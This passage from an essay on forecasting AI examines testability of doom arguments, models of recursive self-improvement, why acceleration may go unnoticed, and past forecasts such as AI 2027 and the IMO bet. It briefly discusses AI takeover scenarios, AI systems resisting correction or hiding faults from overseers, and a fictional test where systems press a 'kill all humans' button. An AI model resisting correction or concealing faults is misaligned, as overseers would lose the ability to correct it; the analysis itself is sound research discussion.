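P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

Your present confidence in a theory must equal the average confidence you expect to have after a test. Suppose you give the theory 50% and think a test has an even chance of revealing blackmail. If finding blackmail would raise your confidence to 60%, finding none must lower it to 40%. When an observation is rare, seeing it can shift your view a lot, while not seeing it shifts your view only slightly. A friendly conversation may therefore be very weak evidence against the theory, but it must be some evidence if unfriendly behaviour counts in the theory's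 favour. A participant in the 2024 discussion made a similar point about MIRI as a whole, arguing that if events have made its researchers more confident, other events would have made them less confident, so their theory was testable all along.

Kokotajlo argued in defence that a theory can be tested only against a rival that predicts something different. Another participant answered that some claims are harder to refute than their opposites. No amount of waiting can disprove the claim that an event will happen one day, but the claim that it will never happen could be disproved tomorrow. Kokotajlo replied that waiting still provides evidence, a little at a time. For example, if an event has a 10% chance of happening each year under one theory, the probability of ten years passing without it is about 35%, compared with 100% under a theory that it never happens. After ten such years, the odds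 on the first theory relative to the second should fall to about a third of what they were. This works only if the theory's supporters commit to some spread of dates, even a wide one.

An untested theory may still be true. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that falsifiability is too simple a standard and that a claim should be judged by how well the evidence supports it. But this doesn't help a forecaster who is very confident without much evidence. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He writes that a great futurist picks out the few rare, narrow aspects of the future that are predictable, and that anyone who claims to have found one has to overcome justified scepticism.

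### What would play the part of the equilibrium

Barnett accepted the chemistry example because theory and experiment both show that reactions settle. He asked what the equivalent was for AI. It would have to be a specific state that hardly depends on how people develop the technology, and there would have to be some reason to think everyone is dead in it.

One way to predict the end state is to consider what is physically possible. Human brains show that matter can be intelligent, living cells show that very small machines can work, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had already reached the limit of either. If research continues long enough, we should therefore expect machines far more capable than people. But the participant who made this argument didn't claim to know whether people, friendly AI systems or hostile ones would end up in charge.

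A year later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) gave a more specific answer in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that practically every job will eventually be automated, and that barriers can delay this but not prevent it. They expect machines that replace workers to be more productive than machines that assist them, so any country that refuses to use the former will fall behind. As evidence that technology follows a fixed course, they point out that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish separately developed irrigation, bureaucracies and standing armies.

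This is a plausible equilibrium, because competition pushes towards it from many starting points. But the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Simultaneous inventions show that many inventions didn't depend on one person, but we can't count the possible inventions that nobody made. The Aztec empire fell to Cortés and his allies two years after he arrived, so broadly similar technology did not give Aztec and Spanish societies similar futures.

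Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about the end state, they have described only who will do the work, not how well people will live. They expect abundance and longer lives. *water above the ocean* also treats the course of technology as fixed, but its conclusion is gloomier, because governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may have little reason to treat them well.

Irreversible changes could also make it easier to predict that the world will settle into a lasting state, but they don't make it easier to predict which one. Humanity could not recover from extinction, and an AI that had taken control might be able to keep it forever. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of permanently losing control to AI and a 3% chance of permanently making AI safe. The chance that one or the other happens within a century is about 98%. Losing control would account for only a quarter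 of those cases, but that share depends on the two yearly chances, which depend in turn on what people do beforehand.

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that "everyone dies" requires the end to be nearly the same however people train the AI, and they claim that it is. They think that a mature AI's preferences are almost certain to differ from ours whatever the training method, and that engineers have to get those preferences right before the AI is strong enough to resist correction. Barnett and colleagues deny both points in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that training adjusts every part of a neural network directly, so its results are much more predictable than those of evolution, and that AI systems will spend a long time strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, which gives people a chance to fix what goes wrong. If they are right, there are at least two possible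 end states, and the period beforehand determines which one we reach.

The two views imply different things about the run-up. If Barnett and colleagues are right, faults that developers correct in one generation of AI systems should mostly stay corrected in more capable ones, whereas if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, similar faults should keep coming back as the systems gain new abilities and meet new situations. Checking whether faults come back is most informative while AI systems are still bad at hiding them, because later a clean record could mean either that the faults are gone or that nobody can find them.

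## Why growth data may not show an approaching acceleration

Measuring how fast AI is improving and watching for acceleration may not give reliable advance notice of a decisive jump, although it is the most obvious method. The equations researchers use to study an intelligence explosion suggest that the acceleration might be too slight to measure until little time is left. They also suggest that a sharp acceleration might come from a burst of progress that soon runs out.

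### The feedback loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues start from a formula that economists already used for other kinds of research. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort, meaning the amount of useful research work going on at a given moment. The speed at which A improves is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of A:

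growth rate = E^λ / A^β.

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate.

As long as people do the research, research effort E grows only as fast as companies hire. The growth rate of A then settles at (λ/β) × n, where n is the growth rate of E. At that rate, the extra staff just make up for the harder problems.

Full automation changes this, because better software now means more research effort. If a new program needs half the computing power to run, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same machines. Software improvements can also make each researcher more capable instead of cheaper, and here Chan and colleagues assume that effective research effort again rises in proportion, which they admit is questionable. With E = kA, where k is a constant, the equation becomes

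dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ,

and the growth rate is c × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress speeds up. If λ and β are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers often state the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

### Nineteen months or sixty-seven

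In their worked example, Chan and colleagues average historical estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements alone raise the efficiency of training. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

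Chan and colleagues stop there, but their calculation can be extended. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 4.5/(1 − 0.763) months in total, or about 19. If λ − β is 0.1 instead of 0.39, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and the total is about 67 months. The table gives both cases and two others in which no explosion happens. The figures are new calculations from the same formula, not published estimates, and in every row the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

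| λ − β | Time for two doublings | Time for four doublings | Doublings pile up at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 7.9 months | 12.6 months | 19 months |
| 0.10 | 8.7 months | 16.3 months | 67 months |
| 0 | 9.0 months | 18.0 months | never |
| −0.10 | 9.3 months | 20.0 months | never |

After two doublings, the 19-month path and the 67-month path differ by less than a month. The 67-month path differs by less than three weeks from one on which progress is already slowing down. Nobody can measure software progress that precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two recent estimates of how fast the efficiency of the whole process of building AI systems is improving, 3.5 times a year and 10 times a year. These imply doubling times of 6.6 and 3.6 months, a far bigger gap than any in the table's column for two doublings.

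A strong acceleration does show up eventually. In this formula, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, so progress is twice as fast as at the start once half the time has passed. On the 19-month path, that happens after nine and a half months, but growth measured over the previous six months would still be only about one and a half times the original pace. On the 67-month path, the pace takes almost three years to double, and almost three years then remain. An observer therefore gets the most warning when the acceleration is weak and hard to notice.

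This example starts only once machines do all the research, and it starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden, possibly large, gain from switching to machine researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, per day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. If AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one company could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands.

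### What past growth reveals

While people do the research, progress is steady whether r is above or below 1, so a straight line on a chart of past progress doesn't show what would happen after automation. Finding out requires comparing the line's slope with the growth of the research effort that produced it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional test, under which an explosion should follow once algorithms do the research themselves if they have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

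The result of this test is uncertain. Chan and colleagues take their figures from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include both values at which progress would fade after automation and values at which it would speed up dramatically.

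Even these intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. The data come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, and some software ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a great deal of computing power and fairly small ones otherwise. If more chips made past software progress possible, r would be lower in a period when software improved but the supply of chips barely grew. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and counting them would raise r. r would also be higher if some research needs a brilliant researcher and can't be done by any number of mediocre ones, because better software would then add more to research effort than the model assumes.

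Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort crudely, by counting the people who have published papers in a field. If a neighbouring field contributed ideas and its workforce grew at a different rate, the estimate of r would be wrong, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Economists have checked these formulas mainly against industries that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the formulas still hold when software quality doubles every few weeks.

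### Why the curve doesn't reach infinity

The formula gives infinite software quality at 19 months because it treats feedback as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an improvement has to be built into a working system before it can help with research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of this feedback the generation time, a term biologists use for populations and epidemiologists use for diseases.

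If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the curve can't have a vertical asymptote, meaning a date before which it passes every finite level. This is true however large each generation's gains are, even if the generation time shrinks, as long as it never falls below some positive minimum.

Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and gains that add up without limit. Generations that take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit within two years. If they instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each generation is astronomically better than the last. When generation times shrink only slightly faster than in the second case, small and diminishing gains are enough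 for an asymptote.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of this idea, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Doubling the speed of the computers would double the speed of the AI researchers running on them. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. The time between generations of computers would shrink towards zero, but only if people or machines could build a new kind of chip in an arbitrarily short time.

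The same limit affects the 17-month example. Its third doubling takes 2.6 months, while a large training run can take three months or more. If improvements come into use only once every three months, the same equation, calculated in three-month steps, gives a pace of progress about six times the original at 19 months, when the continuous formula gives infinity. A fixed generation time therefore removes the infinity but delays the tenfold acceleration only from 17 months to 21. That acceleration matters much more to people living through the run-up than whether the curve has an asymptote, and Ord stresses that a steady tenfold speed-up would already be dangerous.

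Hardly anyone in the field seems to expect infinite progress. Ord compares these formulas to exponential growth, which describes the early stages of many processes well, even though they later reach a limit and level off. An asymptote can also come from the choice of measure rather than from anything unusual in the thing being measured. For example, as a machine's reliability approaches 100%, its average time between failures goes to infinity.

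In the sequence that Ord finds quite plausible, progress starts on a steady exponential path at human speed. It then speeds up as machines take over more of the loop, until the generation time can't get much shorter. After that it follows another steady exponential path at machine speed before levelling off. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends upward only during the transition between the two steady paths. An observer who started measuring after the transition would see a straight line, much steeper than the first.

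Ord also gives a mathematical reason to distrust short runs of data. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so no finite run of measurements can show whether it has one. Suppose AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued for ever, the curve would never reach an asymptote, even though the first few months would look like the start of an explosion to infinity. Measurements over a limited period are still evidence, but extrapolating from them requires assumptions about the shape of the curve.

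### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and the other steps between an idea and a new system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

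Suppose a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the potential benefit gets through. Then R is 0.75. If the company gets better at checking and using the ideas its AI systems produce, so that 80% of the benefit gets through, R rises to 1.2. The company has crossed the threshold without building a more capable model, so tests of the model's ability would not have shown the change.

The pace of research doesn't appear in the formula for R. More staff and chips speed up progress, but in the simplest version of the model they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. Progress can therefore be very fast even when R is below the threshold of 1, and it can be unremarkable when R is above it. The rate at which extra gains grow is roughly proportional to R − 1, so it passes smoothly through zero at the threshold, without a jump.

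The delay between an improvement and its use in research makes the change even harder to see. If this delay is τ, extra gains can't grow at a rate faster than ln(R)/τ, however much research the company does. For example, with R at 1.1 and a delay of six months, a small extra gain takes at least 3.6 years to double. During that time, the ordinary ups and downs of research could easily hide it.

Burtsev simulates several versions of the loop. Without any feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level standing for broad human competence and another 72 to reach a much higher one. With feedback too weak to cross the threshold, it reaches human competence after about 21 years. In another version, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human competence, but AI still reaches it in about 13 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes four and a half years, and the higher level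 follows less than six months later. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts. But the simulations show that feedback can save years without crossing the threshold, and that a brief, small crossing can have lasting effects.

Data from a single company might not show that the industry has passed the threshold. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each improvement at one also produces an average of 0.4 improvements at the other through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more across the two companies. Both could correctly report that their own loop was too weak to sustain itself, even though the two together had passed the threshold.

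### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the loop is now. They ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would speed up even without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone, but it is not sufficient, because it can last for a while and then stop.

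The condition is that three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A one-point rise takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so for the loop to sustain itself, each point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about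 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, though the gain per point has been rising lately.

The comparison depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as one estimate cited in the study suggests, and the other inputs stay the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough. If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for the main training stage of the largest models, the threshold rises to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the researchers behind the study, writing for METR, a nonprofit that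 tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

Taken at face value, the 9% figure means that today's rapid progress still depends on outside inputs. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and that growth could keep progress fast even if the loop is fairly weak. Conversely, if chip supplies grew more slowly just as the loop became self-sustaining, the two changes might cancel out, and total progress would look the same as before.

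The wider economy adds more feedback loops, because AI can raise output and some of that output pays for more chips and research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that an economy only just past the threshold for explosive growth might take "many decades" before output diverges to infinity. This could be hard to notice, because under the one-variable formula, an economy growing at 3% a year with 60 years left before that point would be growing at 3.6% a year after ten years.

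In their model, growth could rise noticeably before it became explosive. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, automating 8% of them would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would make growth explosive. The rise would be visible beforehand provided that automation advanced slowly enough for the economy to adjust. If research were automated quickly, there might be no such warning. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to an infinite result within six years. The 13% figure also depends on the assumption that tasks only people can do never hold up the rest, which Davidson and colleagues consider unrealistic.

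### Whether tipping-point statistics could help

Scientists who study abrupt changes in lakes, ecosystems and the climate face a similar problem, and they look for warning signs using statistics that apply to many kinds of systems. For example, a system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which makes its fluctuations grow. The forecast of a collapse of the Atlantic's circulation used this growth as a warning sign.

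The equations in Burtsev's model imply the same behaviour. If the delay is negligible, a disturbance fades at the rate

v × σ × (1 − R),

where v is the overall pace of progress. As R approaches 1, this falls to zero. When R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, a disturbance takes five times as long to fade. If random disturbances keep arriving at the same rate and size, the variance of the fluctuations also becomes five times as large.

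In principle, an observer could watch how long a company stays ahead of its usual trend after a lucky discovery. If R is low, the advantage should soon disappear as the company runs into harder problems. If each such advantage lasts longer than the one before, the loop may be getting stronger.

But the formula also includes v, which won't stay constant. Suppose the pace of progress triples while R rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Disturbances then fade 20% faster, even though the system is much closer to the threshold, so an observer using the statistic would conclude that the system had moved further from it. The statistics also need many comparable observations, but AI companies release major models only a few times a year, and testers keep replacing their tests as AI systems master them. Scores might also vary more because more companies were releasing more kinds of system, which would cause a false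 alarm.

False alarms are a problem with the Atlantic circulation too. The statistics can also miss a transition, because a large enough shock can push a system past its tipping point without any slowing beforehand. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough that opens up a new set of easy problems raises R at once, so a loop could jump from well below the threshold to well above it. The simulations contain no random disturbances, so they don't show how well the statistics would work on real AI data.

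### What could make an acceleration fizzle

AI is likely to help with some parts of building AI systems more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would only halve. While AI is improving it, the data might look just like the start of an explosion. Progress stalls once the other process uses almost all the computing power still needed, unless AI learns to improve that too.

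Computing power for experiments is a possible bottleneck because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10% on the final training of models it released. If thinking can replace experiments, millions of automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing better tests. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated whether labour and computing power can replace each other, and got opposite answers from two models. Their baseline model suggests they can. The second, which allows for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, suggests that each is of limited use without the other.

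Better algorithms might not remove this obstacle. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, an algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for training. A company can then train a larger model, which needs larger experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone couldn't cause an explosion under those conditions. But researchers already predict some results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get much better at this.

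A shortage of data could hold back some abilities and not others. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can instead learn by attempting problems and seeing whether the attempts succeed. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could accelerate alone, and someone who tracked only coding and mathematics scores would then overestimate how fast everything else was changing.

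Long training runs limit how often a new system can appear. Companies might reduce the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. A METR article by the two researchers who wrote the economic study lists most of these reasons why an acceleration might fizzle. It says that none of them has overwhelming evidence behind it and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

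Tasks that are hard to automate limit the final speed, but they can also hide how close a large acceleration is. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does its share 100 times as fast as people do. If AI can do half the work, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, because the human half still takes as long as before. With 90% automated, it goes about nine times as fast, and with 99% about 50 times. Automating the last 1% doubles the speed again, to 100 times. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks like these don't prevent explosive growth if further tasks are automated fast enough. Data from the years when people still did half the work would show a modest and perhaps quite steady improvement, whether AI was six months or thirty years away from mastering the remaining tasks.

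## How well forecasters have described the next few years of AI

If the period before transformative AI is as hard to describe as Yudkowsky and Soares think, forecasters should already have trouble describing AI a few years ahead. They have predicted the general course of events better than that view implies. They have been less accurate about test scores and revenue, which they have usually underestimated, and about how companies and the public would react.

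### A story written in 2021

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT, is a fictional history of 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on.

Much of Kokotajlo's essay has proved accurate. He predicted that in 2023 companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model and earn the money back within a year or so, while everyone argued about whether chatbots have common sense. By 2025, bigger models would be out of fashion, and researchers would get better answers by letting models run for longer and by organising several of them into "bureaucracies" that divide up a task. In 2026, AI assistants would finally do useful work and investors would be wildly excited about them, but the world economy would grow no faster than before. In Collier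 (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo explained that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was for each technology. He thought he had been rather lucky with the exact years.

Kokotajlo expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse. He also expected AI agents to come from training language models on games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead. His biggest miss was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, but he isn't sure, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

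Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world, but one bad forecast about factories is weak evidence for such a general rule. Kokotajlo disagreed with Collier. He had predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive soon, and he had underestimated how quickly chatbots would spread, forecasting hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026 when the actual number is in the billions.

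The story stops at the end of 2026, although Kokotajlo had meant to continue until "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc". He later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about, so he put the earlier years online first and never finished the rest. He managed to describe the year before the takeover, so the unfinished draft is weaker support than it seems for the view that the decisive period is hard to describe.

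According to Kokotajlo, many people who thought transformative AI was more than 20 years away found his story plausible, without realising that its events, if they happened in real life, would be strong evidence that something drastic was close. Nothing in the story's account of 2025 or 2026 makes this obvious. In the story, researchers find that some AI systems will press a "kill all humans" button in certain tests, but they can also set up tests in which the systems refuse, so hardly anyone is shocked.

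### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and several colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he founded, published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. This one continues to superintelligence. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and gives a month-by-month account of 2027. Unreliable AI agents appear in mid-2025, and by the end of that year OpenBrain has a model especially good at helping with AI research. Chinese spies steal a later model in February 2027, AI takes over programming in March, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year.

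In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored each of its own measurable predictions by how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule. The average in February 2026 was about 0.65. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, were far behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but the scenario overestimated the gap between rival companies. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the real leader was at most two months ahead.

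These scores can be turned into dates. The scenario puts the move from automated programming to superintelligence between the start and the end of 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, that becomes 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that the scenario is wrong only about the pace, because a single multiplier can't correct for missing steps or steps in the wrong order.

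The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged and scored. It is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which the group considers less important. Time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Its score is 0.66 using the graph the group published in 2025, which contained an error, and 1.04 using the model behind the graph. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research looked behind schedule mainly because the group lowered its estimate of the starting point in response to a METR trial published after the scenario. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had done the grading, put the overall figure closer to 75%.

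A month later the group revised its forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The model estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasters had relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

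For the uplift method, Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that an automated coder would raise it to 20, and that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would move the date to late 2027.

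All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging, but its members still disagreed a good deal. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range was very wide, from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The Olympiad bet

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold under exam conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

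The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports how other forecasters answered the same question in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

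In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A prediction market on the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

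The forecast about the hardest problem, by contrast, resolved as "no", partly because of its wording. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. A Google DeepMind system had solved that year's problem 6 in 2024, though not within the time limit. But Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count as the hardest if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Both were true in 2024, and the system failed to solve problem 3.

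Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand could therefore favour Yudkowsky by two to one afterwards. Had no AI won gold, the odds would have moved only to about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, because both men thought gold unlikely. By the same reasoning, the result favours Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about seven to one. A commenter objected that two to one was far too large a shift, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that a smaller one would be reasonable.

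Christiano had written in advance that if he lost the bet, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would also take the loss as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, because he thought his picture of the next few years was clear enough that a gold medal would surprise him. He didn't think it would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where companies invest heavily, because few people had worked on getting AI to prove theorems.

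The medal also depended on which problems the organisers happened to choose. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. A slightly different exam could have reversed the result of the bet.

A larger set of bets would have been more informative, but the two men had trouble finding more. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would be taking a risk too, but found none that would be settled in time. A bet on the growth of world output was unattractive because, if Yudkowsky was right, the world would probably end before he could collect.

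### Test scores, revenue and public concern

Forecasts of quantities are easier to score, and there are many more of them. Around the start of 2025, the group AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be by the end of the year. It recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
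|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
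| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were close on most of the tests but predicted only about half the actual revenue. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

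People who expected transformative AI by 2030 forecast the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. The accuracy of these forecasts is therefore a poor guide to whose longer-term view is right, since people can expect the same scores but disagree about how much those scores matter.

Other groups did worse on capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

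*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that people would have done pretty well if they had expected whatever company leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen.

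Todd, who writes about AI, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median revenue forecast was too high, at $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

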